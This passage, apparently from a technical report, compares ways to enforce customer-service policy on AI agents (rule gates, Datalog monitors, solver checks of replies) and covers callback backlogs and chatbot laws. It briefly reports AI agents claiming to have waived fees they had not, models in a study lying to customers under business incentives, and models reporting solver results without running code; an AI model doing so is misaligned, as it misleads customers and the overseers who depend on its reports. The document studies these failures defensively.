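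Of the 40 retail violations that remained, 21 involved two clauses that no compiled rule covered. The model had proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy. When the compiler misses a clause, the gate doesn't enforce it, and its logs don't show the gap.

### Other ways to enforce a policy

FORGE, by Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, also uses fixed rules but can take more of the conversation's history into account. People write the rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, or have a model translate them. The 12-month limit might look like this:

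```
Deny(a) :- Actions(a),
           is_tool(a, "waive_late_fee"),
           account = tool_arg(a, "account"),
           WaivedInPast12Months(account).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". FORGE records every message, tool call and result in a graph that shows which events could have influenced which. Before an action runs, a program called a reference monitor looks up the relevant part of the graph and applies the rules, so a rule can require that a particular check or approval happened before the action.

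FORGE formally guarantees that an action the policy denies will never run, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. The guarantee does not cover whether the Datalog matches the written policy, so people have to check that separately.

Palumbo and colleagues tested it with three leading models from late 2025 and early 2026. Those models needed blocking much less often than Gemma did, in 68 of 600 airline trials and 131 of 1,368 retail trials. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline trials and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail trials. The effect varied by model. GPT-5.2's chance of succeeding at an airline task in all four attempts rose from 34% to 62%, while Gemini's fell from 76% to 68%.

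In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) had a model write the rules as ordinary program code. Their system, ToolGuard, matches each policy statement to the tools it governs and writes examples of requests that obey or break it. It turns the examples into tests, then writes a guard for each tool and revises the code until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. The best fully generated guards passed an average of 75% of separate tests that the researchers wrote by hand. With these guards, agents succeeded in 68.5% of attempts, up from 45.0%, on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden. Their chance of succeeding in all ten attempts at a task rose from 22.7% to 50.0%.

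Fixed rules work poorly for conditions that depend on what people said. A database has no field for "the customer agreed after seeing the full price", and a program that searches for the word "yes" will miss "go ahead, then". *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) therefore uses a second language model to decide. Before each state-changing call, this model receives the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool, then either allows the call or returns feedback on what is missing. When the researchers hid the conversation from this model, agents failed every attempt at the airline tasks that required a change.

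PolicyGuard raised the share of airline tasks that agents completed in all four attempts by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4, 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it has to run a model for every state-changing call. Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard and found that conversations took 74% longer with it than with their gate, while task success did not differ significantly.

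A model can also get simple facts wrong. When Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review agents' calls, it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. The supplier should therefore use ordinary code to count to 30.

PolicyGuide, from the same team as PolicyGuard, intervenes earlier. A model turns the policy into a workflow graph, which maps the steps each kind of request requires. Each time the customer writes, a checking model finds the first uncompleted step and prompts the agent to do it. This helps most when the order of steps matters, as in repairing a phone connection, where much of the work happens before the agent changes any record.

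With GPT 5.4 as the agent, PolicyGuide raised the share of tasks completed in all four attempts from 19% to 61% for telecom, from 46% to 62% for the airline, and from 60% to 61% for retail. The average across the three rose from 42% to 62%. Giving the agent the graph without the checking model improved telecom results much less and made retail results worse. PolicyGuide can't guarantee compliance, because it stops only the agent's first unauthorized call after each customer message. If the agent ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call, the call goes through.

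| System | What makes the decision | Guarantee | Cost while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, by Yu and colleagues | Fixed rules over tool results and user messages | Denied calls don't run, but missed clauses go unenforced | Microseconds per call |
| FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues | Datalog rules over the recorded history | Denied actions don't run, if the monitor sees every action and its facts are right | Usually under a millisecond per call |
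| ToolGuard, by Zwerdling and colleagues | Program code that a model wrote in advance | Same verdict on the same facts, but the code may be wrong | No model call |
| PolicyGuard, by Kang and colleagues | A model that reads the whole conversation | None | One model call per state-changing call |
| PolicyGuide, by Kang and colleagues | A model that follows a workflow graph | None | About one model call per customer message |

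We can't rank all five from the published results, because the researchers used different agents, tasks and measures. In the best direct comparison, GPT 5.4 attempted the same 50 airline tasks four times under each setup. Without help, it completed 46% of the tasks in all four attempts, compared with 52% with ToolGuard, 58% with PolicyGuard and 62% with PolicyGuide. The PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide team ran that comparison, which didn't include NOMOS or FORGE.

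Zhang, Kweon and Han's *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) offers a better basis for choosing. They gave agents a project whose steps had to happen in a certain order, and varied only how the agent learned which steps were done. Without step-by-step reasoning, a large open model completed 38% of projects from the conversation alone and 55% with an accurate checklist. This rose to 84% when a program told it what to do at each turn, and 98% when the program also blocked wrong actions. On another benchmark, the program had to judge whether a piece of free text was a cue to act, and blocking actions based on that judgment made a smaller model perform worse than it did with no help.

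Rules about dates, amounts and earlier waivers are therefore well suited to a hard block, but the supplier should have a person decide whether a customer's hardship deserves an exception.

### Unclear clauses, wrongful refusals and changing rules

Policy is hardest to translate into code where it is vague. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which uses models to turn policy documents into rules, warns that ambiguous or context-dependent language can produce incomplete or wrong rules. It also warns that its compact rule format may not capture time limits. Datalog has no built-in notion of time either, so a programmer would have to supply the 30-day and 12-month calculations separately. *Confidently Wrong* reports that exceptions make decision trees for legislation grow rapidly, and that people then have to check large rule sets for consistency by hand.

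A gate can also refuse customers something the policy allows. One airline clause reads "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", so NOMOS blocked the flight-change tool for those reservations. This also blocked cabin upgrades, which use the same tool and which another clause allows for basic economy passengers. The researchers' hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so their checker counted legitimate upgrades as violations, though too few to affect the results much.

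ToolGuard's wrongful refusals can stop an agent from completing tasks. In Kang and colleagues' tests, ToolGuard cut the share of airline tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all four attempts from 72% to 58%. On tasks that required a change, the share fell from 50% to 19%. Kang and colleagues attribute the drop to the guards being unable to see the conversation. However, Zwerdling and colleagues describe guards that do receive the chat history, and the later *POLICYGUIDE* paper describes them the same way. The results may reflect the particular guards that Kang and colleagues generated, and a different set might refuse fewer customers.

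Rules also change. If the supplier cuts its waiver period from 60 days to 30, it has to update the website, the AI's documents and the gate together, and decide which limit applies to bills it has already sent. If it doesn't update the AI's documents, the AI will offer waivers that the gate blocks. Recompiling the rules is cheap. NOMOS needed 40 model calls for the airline policy, which cost about a dollar with a commercial model. Most of the expense is in having someone check the new compiled rules against the new policy text.

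Finally, a gate cannot make the AI attempt a call that it should make. If the AI wrongly tells an eligible customer that she is too late and never tries to waive the fee, the gate has no call to check. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system.

### Why the code doesn't reveal the staff memo

The gate allowed the payment-plan customer's waiver because the published rule allows it, so a more careful translation of the rule into code would not have blocked it. NOMOS checks its rules against the tools, Palumbo and colleagues check theirs against the written requirements, and ToolGuard derives its tests from the policy document. None of these steps would uncover a memo held by the billing team. The replay wouldn't find the problem either, because it looks for rules that block too much, and this one blocks too little by the staff's standard.

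The specialist therefore still restores the fee on Thursday, although the supplier has encoded its published rule correctly.

To find the memo, the supplier has to compare the code with what staff do. It could run the encoded rule over the past year's waiver requests and list the cases where staff decided differently. Payment-plan customers would stand out on that list. The supplier could also apply the same gate to the staff's billing software, with an added rule against restoring a properly waived fee. The specialist would then have to give a reason for overriding that rule, which would reveal the memo before the customer lost her money.

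### The action stops but the sentence goes out

Suppose the gate blocks the waiver for the customer who already had one in October, but the AI writes "I've waived your fee" anyway. The supplier's records are correct, but the customer wrongly believes she owes nothing. Without the gate, the unauthorized waiver would have gone through and the AI's statement would have been true.

The AI can also promise a waiver without trying to grant one, and then the gate never runs. Yu and colleagues state that NOMOS does not cover rules about what an agent may *say*. To catch either statement, the supplier has to check the reply itself before the customer sees it.

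## Checking the reply itself against the rules

The AI can misstate a rule without making a tool call that the gate could check. Suppose a customer asks on day 20 whether she can still get a late fee waived, and the AI wrongly replies that the limit is 14 days. She pays the $40 fee, and her account shows only an ordinary payment.

A program can check a report such as "I've waived your fee" against the account, and the detect-and-rewrite fix covers promised callbacks. Checking a statement about what the rules allow is harder because the program has to work out what the rules imply for the particular customer, which formal checking does with logic.

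### Turning a reply into logic

The supplier first writes its policy as logical constraints. The published late-fee rule needs three. They appear here in SMT-LIB, a standard language for such constraints, which puts each operator before the things it applies to and uses `=>` for "if … then":

```
Rule 1: (=> (and (<= daysSinceBill 30) (not recentWaiver))
            waiverAllowed)
Rule 2: (=> (> daysSinceBill 30) (not waiverAllowed))
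Rule 3: (=> recentWaiver (not waiverAllowed))
```

Next, a language model turns the reply into claims that use the same variables. "You qualify for a waiver" becomes `waiverAllowed = true`. The program adds the facts about the customer and passes everything to an SMT solver, which determines whether the formulas are satisfiable, meaning that some combination of values makes them all true at once. If they are unsatisfiable, the reply contradicts the rules or the facts.

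Here is the result when the AI says "You qualify for a waiver" to the two customers from the gate example:

| | Payment-plan customer | Customer with an earlier waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Days since the bill | 17 | 15 |
| Waiver in the past 12 months | No | Yes |
| Claim | `waiverAllowed = true` | `waiverAllowed = true` |
| Result | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |

For the second customer, the solver can also return an unsatisfiable core, a minimal set of formulas that can't all be true. Here the core consists of Rule 3, the October waiver, and the claim. The 30-day limit isn't in the core, so the AI can correct its reply without apologizing for the wrong thing.

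Consistency alone is a weak test. If the program had no record of earlier waivers, "You qualify" would be satisfiable for both customers, since each might have had none. To prove that the payment-plan customer qualifies, the solver adds "she does not qualify" to her facts. The result is unsatisfiable because Rule 1 requires the waiver, so the reply follows from the published rule. But the staff memo isn't among the constraints, so the reply passes even though billing will later contradict it.

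### California's food-assistance notices

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla 2026, FAccT) applied this method to CalFresh, California's version of the federal food-assistance program. When a county refuses or ends someone's benefits, it must send a notice that explains the legal basis. The study tested whether a solver could determine if that explanation justified the outcome.

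The researchers built a fixed vocabulary from the state's regulations, with terms such as "gross income" and "household size". OpenAI's o1 model translated each provision into a rule, which they stored with its citation. They did not have the original case files, so they reconstructed each case's explanation, outcome and facts from 50 published hearing decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The model also translated the explanations into the same vocabulary.

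In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his gross income was over the limit for a household of one. The rule and the explanation came out the same:

```
Implies(GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit(HouseholdSize),
        Not(Applicant_Eligible))
```

His income was $2,678.41 and the limit used was $2,082, so the solver returned satisfiable. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, it returned unsatisfiable and pointed to the income provision. (At his hearing, the man said someone had told him that his unemployment benefits would not count as income. A check on the notice cannot catch a mistake like that.)

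The researchers reversed the outcome in all 50 cases to create contradictions. The solver classified both the original and reversed versions correctly in every category except student status, where it was right 90% of the time. The paper gives an overall accuracy of 97.7%, but its category figures average 98%.

Naming the rule at fault was harder. The researchers scored this with F1, which falls when the solver misses the right provision or names extra ones. Scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. The researchers say the provisions the solver named consistently included the right one. If so, a score of 0.51 means the solver typically named about three provisions when only one was at fault.

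This was an easy test because reversing an outcome creates a blatant contradiction and each test case depended on a single provision. An error in a real county's notice would more likely be a wrong limit or an overlooked exception. The San Diego hearing decision lists two income limits, $1,354 and $2,082, and the household's status determines which applies. The man's income exceeded both, but the choice of limit would decide the case for someone earning $1,700. The study doesn't show how well the method catches such errors.

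A failed explanation doesn't prove that the decision was wrong either. Suppose a county tells a household that its benefits are ending because of excess income, but the household earns less than the limit. The explanation fails, but the household may still be ineligible because it has moved out of state. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla argue that the explanation must satisfy the law on its own, even when a reliable rule engine made the decision, because people use the explanation to decide whether and how to appeal. If the supplier correctly refuses the customer with the October waiver but wrongly tells her that she asked too late, she may spend an afternoon proving the date of her request.

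### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a check of this kind to companies that run chatbots. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that replies follow a company's rules. According to the product's more careful documentation, *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, language models translate the text into logic and may make errors, and then a solver checks the logic. The mathematical guarantee covers only the solver's step, so a translation error can still make the result wrong.

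*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and a later version of the paper (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives more detail. A model first splits the policy document into passages and translates each into rules, which staff can inspect and test. To check a reply, several models (three in the published tests) independently translate the question and answer. By default, the system gives a verdict only if all the translations agree in meaning.

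The check can return more than "true" or "false". For the supplier, the main results would look like this:

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The reply follows from the rules | "You asked after 17 days and have had no waiver this year, so you qualify." |
| Invalid | The reply contradicts the rules | "You had a waiver in October, but you qualify for another." |
| Satisfiable | The reply could be true or false | "You asked after 17 days, so you qualify." |
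| Impossible | The stated facts conflict with the rules, or the rules with each other | A request on day 45, when the system holds both the old 60-day limit and the new 30-day one |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | "You should be fine." |
| No translations | The rules have no variables for the statement | "You can change the app's colors." |

A solver is especially useful when rules interact. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can afford a park visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. With the usual 40% discount, the visit costs $35.75. But the park also sells $15 of admission credit for $9. Using the credit cuts her discount to 25% but lowers the total to about $35.34, which she can afford. The solver found both possibilities and returned Satisfiable. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer.

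A Valid result covers only the parts of a reply that the system translated. In AWS's example, a student says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note, and the system may return Valid if it has no variable for fake notes. The system also takes its facts from the conversation, so the supplier would need to add facts from its billing system to the text before the check, as it does for the gate.

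An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness", but they define this as the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. Their system approved 179 of 1,689 replies, and 10 of those approvals (about one in 18) were wrong. It approved only 14.9% of the correct replies. They defend the trade-off because a company can rewrite an unapproved reply or send it to staff, whereas a wrongful approval reaches the customer.

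Those tests used rules that nobody had reviewed. In a small case study with 62 test statements about Ryanair's refund policy, several person-hours of review eliminated both wrongful approvals and raised the share of correct replies that the system recognized from 25% to 45.5%. The reviewers had run some of the same tests while fixing the rules, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new questions. In a test with reviewed policies from six businesses, a model revised its answers using the checker's feedback, and the share rated Valid rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Each check took 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is a long wait in a chat.

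### How often the translation is wrong

In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to translate English into SMT-LIB and tested it on a logic benchmark. Its first translation was exactly right 44.1% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts was right 55.2% of the time. A leading model translating a real policy would probably do better.

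Their results also give a reason not to trust agreement too much. Another model in the test, Qwen3-14B, was right 42.7% of the time both on the first attempt and after ten, and trying again never fixed a mistake. Amazon's use of several different models should help, but they could all misread an unclear clause in the same way.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested stronger models on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law. The model translated each rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a solver compared the two logical versions. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the versions matched for 45% to 67% of rules. Having a model find and repair the faulty step raised the figure to between 79% and 95%.

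A match doesn't prove that the translation is right, because both versions may omit the same condition. When a small model was used to compare meanings, about 16% of the matching rules still seemed to differ from the original text, though the researchers acknowledge that this is a rough measure. The rules that were hard to repair often had exceptions, nested conditions, or thresholds that depended on something else. If the supplier published its payment-plan exclusion, the new rule would contain such an exception.

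Swapping the "if" and "then" parts of a rule can make the solver miss a wrong reply. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists this swap among the standard translation errors. Suppose a model reversed Rule 1 to read "if a waiver is allowed, the customer asked within 30 days and has had no recent waiver." That is true, but it only repeats Rules 2 and 3. Nothing would require the supplier to grant a waiver, so the solver would find no contradiction when the AI refused an eligible customer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a passing result on a wrong formula gives false assurance.

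Translation is improving. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined translations of statements into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. One system produced valid Lean 87.2% of the time, but its output was both valid and correct in meaning only 57.7% of the time. For two newer models, however, a review attributed only 4 of 54 rejected translations to translation errors, which suggests that the grading model wrongly rejected most of the others.

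The supplier can have people write and check its three late-fee constraints by hand, so that only the reply needs translating. For longer policies, *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a formal specification, the checking code, and a machine-checked proof that the two agree, so people have to review only the specification. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in extracting facts from text. The supplier should also take each verdict from the solver's own output, because *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that language models sometimes report a solver-style result without running the code.

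### Simpler designs

The supplier can also avoid translating replies by limiting what the AI may write. The gate already returns a decision and a reason, such as "already waived once in 12 months". A template can turn this into "We can't waive this fee because we waived another one on October 12." No language model is involved, so the sentence always matches the decision. It will still be wrong if the program is wrong, and incomplete if the reason is incomplete. The late-fee gate stops at the first failed check, so a customer who both asked late and had a recent waiver is told only about the deadline. If a model rewrites the template to sound friendlier, the result needs checking again.

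Approved wording suits important statements that don't come from a decision, such as the length of the waiver period or how to complain. Staff write the sentence in advance, and the AI only chooses when to use it. An and colleagues similarly use fixed "if … then" templates to show encoded rules to a company's staff, because a model might invent details. They didn't test approved wording in replies to customers, so the argument for using it there is mostly common sense. Approved answers can also be true in general but incomplete for the person asking, as happened with the immigration chatbot Emma. The program should send the approved sentence exactly as written, and the supplier still has to check anything the AI adds around it.

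A second language model can judge replies by reading them alongside the policy. An and colleagues compared this with their own system on the same 1,689 decisions:

| Checker | Correct replies approved (of 1,131) | Faulty replies approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Solver, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
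| Model as judge, three verdicts must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| Model as judge, one verdict after extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

The judge with extended reasoning approved almost four times as many correct replies as the strictest solver setup, and its approvals were only slightly less reliable. It also approved nearly five times as many faulty replies. The researchers made the faulty replies mechanically, by removing or reversing conditions, so the comparison may not hold for mistakes that chatbots make on their own.

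For a $40 fee, the supplier would probably do best with templates for decisions, approved wording for deadlines, and a judge for everything else. The solver makes more sense for a lender or insurer, where rules interact and one wrong approval can cost thousands.

### Vague terms and true replies that mislead

A solver can check a numerical deadline, but it can't determine whether a customer asked within a "reasonable" time. Lawyers call such terms open-textured, because their meaning depends on the circumstances. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla accept that welfare law contains standards and discretionary judgments that symbolic rules can't fully capture. Bhat and colleagues give "prioritize customer satisfaction" as an example of a guideline difficult to check reliably.

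If the programmers replace "reasonable" with 30 days, they have made a new rule, and someone with authority should approve it. If they keep the vague term, the constraint can depend on a decision by staff. Suppose the supplier also waives fees for "genuine hardship". The variable `hardshipAccepted` would become true only when a billing specialist records that the customer qualifies, and until then the AI could say only that billing will consider the request. The solver can still check everything else in the reply.

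Some replies mislead by omission. A solver catches this when the missing fact is a condition of what the reply claims. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example of a policy that grants parental leave to employees who have a year of service and submit a form. If the chatbot says "You qualify" and mentions only the year of service, the result is Satisfiable, and the operator can add the form requirement before sending the reply.

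A solver doesn't detect when the AI fails to mention a better option. Suppose the payment-plan customer asks whether she can pay the $40 in two parts, and the AI correctly says yes. The answer doesn't contradict the late-fee rule, but she'd surely rather know that she can ask for a waiver.

A company's interests can make such silence more likely. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents in eight fields, including refunds, security deposits and debt collection. It first confirmed that each model knew what the customer was owed, then gave it a business reason to prefer a different outcome. Some models lied in several fields without being told to. In five of the eight fields, the most common technique was to cite a false policy, which a check against the real policy could catch. But the benchmark counts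 a lie only when the agent's exact words contain a false claim, and it records separately whether the agent mentioned what the customer was owed. An agent that offers store credit without mentioning the refund the customer is owed therefore isn't counted as lying.

To catch omissions of this kind, the supplier needs a rule about what a reply must contain. For example, if a customer asks about a late fee and qualifies for a waiver, the reply has to mention the waiver. A program can use the account to work out whether the customer qualifies, and a second model can check whether the reply mentions the waiver. The supplier has to write that rule itself, because its published policy covers when it will waive a fee but not when it will tell customers about waivers.

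## Promises that staff must keep

The supplier can check the rules and dates in a reply before the customer reads it, but no program can confirm in advance that a billing specialist will call her by Friday. That depends on whether her case reaches someone in billing who has time to call. When Tang and colleagues gave their support agent a ticketing tool, agentive failures (promises that depend on staff the AI has no way to reach) disappeared. But their test ended at the ticket, so it didn't show whether staff then did what the customer had been promised.

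### Calls, reviews and approvals

A customer can easily check a promise like "Someone will call you," because she knows whether her phone rang. "Your case will be reviewed" is much harder to check, because a specialist who opens the account for ten seconds has arguably reviewed it, and the customer would never know. The supplier can make this promise useful by naming a decision and saying how she will hear about it: "Billing will decide on your waiver by Friday and email you the answer."

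An AI that tells a customer "A supervisor can approve this" is wrong if the staff memo binds supervisors too. Even if supervisors can make exceptions, the customer will probably think approval is likely. If supervisors grant one such request in twenty, the AI should tell her that they rarely approve them.

### When a handoff is complete

A handoff is complete when a named queue has accepted the case with its context and deadline. A ticket alone isn't enough, because software can create one that nobody is responsible for reading.

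The queue needs a name because tickets can go to the wrong team, as they did in Devanathan and colleagues' simulated airline. It also has to accept the case, because a request alone doesn't oblige staff to act. The queue's software could do this automatically by checking that billing handles this kind of case and has time before the deadline, then returning a confirmation.

The context should include what the AI told the customer. If the specialist sees only a payment plan and a $40 waiver, she will apply the memo and restore the fee. If the case also contains the sentence "I've waived your fee", she at least knows that restoring it would contradict what the supplier told the customer. The deadline in the queue must also match the one the customer heard.

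The AI should promise a call only after it receives confirmation that the queue has accepted the case. If the queue rejects the case, the AI should say that it could not arrange a call and give billing's telephone number and hours.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose the AI promises 200 callbacks a day and staff can make 160. The backlog grows by 40 a day. If *a* is the number of calls promised each day and *c* the number completed, then after *n* working days:

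backlog = n × (a − c)

wait for the last customer in line = backlog ÷ c

| Working days | Backlog | Wait for the last customer in line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | A quarter of a working day |
| 4 | 160 | 1 working day |
| 5 | 200 | 1¼ working days |
| 8 | 320 | 2 working days |
| 20 | 800 | 5 working days |

A standard promise of a call within one working day therefore holds for four days. From the fifth day, staff break it for people at the back of the line, even though they work as fast as before and the AI's wording hasn't changed. This assumes that staff call the oldest cases first. If they called the newest first, most customers would get a call quickly, but 40 a day might never get one.

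Hiring enough people to make 200 calls a day would stop the backlog from growing but wouldn't reduce it. After 20 days, 800 customers would still be waiting, and each new customer would wait four days. At 240 calls a day, staff would need another 20 working days to clear the backlog.

Capacity is easy to overestimate. A team that dials 200 numbers a day completes only 160 calls if customers miss one in five. Average demand can also mislead. If 120 customers need a call on Monday and 200 on Tuesday, the average matches the team's capacity of 160, but the team still ends Tuesday 40 calls behind because it cannot use Monday's spare hours to call people who have not yet asked.

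### Taking the promised time from the queue

Since the wait depends on the backlog, a fixed phrase such as "within one working day" in the system prompt will sooner or later be wrong. The promised time should come from the live queue:

promised time = now + (cases ahead ÷ calls completed per working hour) + a safety margin

Say it is 2 p.m. on Wednesday. Billing works from 9 to 5 and completes 20 calls an hour. With 120 cases ahead, the customer's turn comes after six working hours, at noon on Thursday, so the AI can safely promise a call by the end of Thursday. With 400 cases ahead, her turn comes at 10 a.m. on Monday, so billing could not keep a promise to call by Friday.

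This calculation is still an estimate, and the call will be late if urgent cases jump ahead of hers. The supplier can avoid this by booking appointments, so that the AI reserves one of Thursday's 160 places and nobody else can take it. The supplier should keep a few places unbooked in case staff are sick. Once Thursday is full, the booking tool offers Friday, even if the customer presses for something sooner.

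Neither method shortens the wait. If 200 customers a day still need calls, appointments will be booked further ahead each day, at the same rate as the backlog grows in the table. But customers now know how long the wait is and can decide whether to accept it. To shorten the wait, the supplier has to add staff or stop promising calls that nobody needs. For example, if the AI has properly waived the $40 fee, a specialist probably doesn't need to call about it. Forty unnecessary calls a day would account for the whole shortfall.

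### What happened to Social Security callbacks

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, makes a very large number of callbacks. Its record measures the institution's follow-through rather than an AI's behavior. In *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), auditors from the SSA Office of the Inspector General examined calls to the national telephone line from October 2024 through September 2025.

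If a caller asks for an employee and the estimated wait is over five minutes, SSA offers to call back without the caller losing their place in the queue. During the year, 23.8 million callers received a callback, while employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who had not chosen one. In its main measure, the average speed of answer, SSA counts anyone who accepts the first callback offer as having waited zero minutes.

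| Month | Average speed of answer | Average wait on hold, without a callback | Average wait for a callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 13 minutes | 51 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| January 2025 | 30 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| September 2025 | 7 minutes | 19 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |

The auditors found SSA's published figures accurate. The agency counts only time spent actively waiting on hold, and someone waiting at home for a callback is free to do other things. But if we include the wait for callbacks, and assume September had the same mix of callers as the whole year, the average time to reach an employee that month was about 50 minutes instead of 7. A manager who watched only the average speed of answer would also see it improve whenever more callers accepted callbacks, even if the callbacks came later. The supplier should therefore measure from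 the customer's request to the start of the conversation.

SSA gives callers no estimate of when the callback will come. If employees don't get to it by the end of the day, SSA cancels the request instead of carrying it over to the next day. Staff start each morning without a backlog, but SSA drops overdue commitments without meeting them. About 25 million calls that year ended without service, but that total includes people who hung up, missed three callback attempts, or found every line busy, so it is not a count of broken promises.

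The audit also suggests how much staffing matters. In July 2025, SSA began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national line, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Those employees did no field office work on the days they answered national calls. SSA said it had found no major problems in the field offices so far, but the auditors did not verify this. A supplier that moves people from disputes to callbacks should look for a new backlog in disputes.

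Reaching an employee doesn't always settle the matter either. The audit reports that, on average, 87% of callers who answered a post-call survey said their issue was resolved on the first contact. The survey records what callers believed, so it doesn't show whether SSA later did what the employee said it would.

### What California will require

From January 1, 2027, a California law, Assembly Bill 1609 (Chapter 733 of the Statutes of 2026), will set time limits for reaching a person at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in *Customer service chatbots* (2026) that chatbots are "increasingly prevalent, and everybody hates them." The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), who wrote the bill, argued that people can suffer serious consequences when they cannot reach a human about matters such as utilities,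 housing or health care.

The enacted text, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), forbids these businesses to pass off a customer service chatbot as human. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the business must make a good faith effort to provide one of two things:

- a connection to a customer service agent within 15 minutes
- a specific appointment, within one business day, at which an agent will call or connect with the customer

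After the first connection, the business must also try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests made by email, web form or voicemail.

The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) lists only a $10,000 maximum. It also includes a power for the attorney general to write regulations, which appeared in earlier drafts but is not in the enacted text on the same page. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer who never receives the promised call cannot sue under it.

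The law applies to the invented supplier if it is large enough and has customers in California, since the exemptions for regulated utilities cover only telephone and water services. But the law's time limits apply only when a customer asks for a person, and the payment-plan customer asked for a waiver; the AI offered the call. If she had asked for a person on Tuesday, "by Friday" would not comply because it gives no specific appointment and may be more than one business day away.

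The law also has no separate provision for an agent who misses the appointment. A prosecutor could argue that a business that regularly misses appointments is not making a good faith effort. The business could reply that it met the law's definition of such an effort by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply.

### New York City's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its own rule in October 2026. The rule is not yet in force, and the public can comment until December 18 (city announcement in Newsroom America, *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal*, 2026). *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city and cover telephone menus as well as AI. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody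 Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the provisions in more detail.

| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Any that do business in the city |
| Reaching a person | Within 15 minutes, or by appointment within one business day | One step, such as "Press 0", into a queue with an estimated wait |
| If staff are busy or away | The appointment | One of several alternatives, including a callback with a stated timeframe |
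| Penalty | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500, plus restitution |
| Records | None required | Yearly counts, including customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours |

A company that offered no such route to a person would have to prove that it was not breaking the rule. The city would not cap the wait, but it would make companies tell customers how long the wait is likely to be. An earlier version of California's AB 1609 also required an estimate of the time to reach an agent, according to an Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted text does not.

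Requiring an estimate may do more for consistency, because a company has to check its queue to give one. But for a callback, the proposal as Brinsa describes it requires only a stated timeframe, which a company could invent. The proposed logs might not reveal this. According to the summary on Brinsa's site, Chatbots Behaving Badly, they would record whether a customer reached a person, entered a queue or received an alternative, but not whether anyone made the promised call.

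Brinsa also asks whether the person who answers can fix the problem, since a representative who cannot reverse a charge leaves the customer stuck again. This matters particularly for billing. The city cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved, but only 17% of billing disputes. The supplier's customers with billing problems are therefore likely to need someone with authority over the account.

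### Are fixed response times too rigid?

Zbur's original bill would have required a live representative within five minutes. The think tank Reason Foundation called the bill's response times "too rigid" in its March 2026 testimony, *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). The objection has force because demand is uneven. If 20 people ask for an agent in a normal hour and 120 do so after the monthly bills go out, a company that must connect everyone within minutes has to employ enough people for the busiest hour and pay many of them to sit idle the rest of the time. Customers would presumably bear some of that cost.

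In June, a business coalition led by CalChamber (2026) asked that callbacks and scheduled appointments count as compliance with the rule. The enacted law allows appointments, which resolves most of the objection because a company can spread a busy hour's requests over the next business day. The law also excuses failures caused by emergencies, outages and unforeseen circumstances beyond the company's control.

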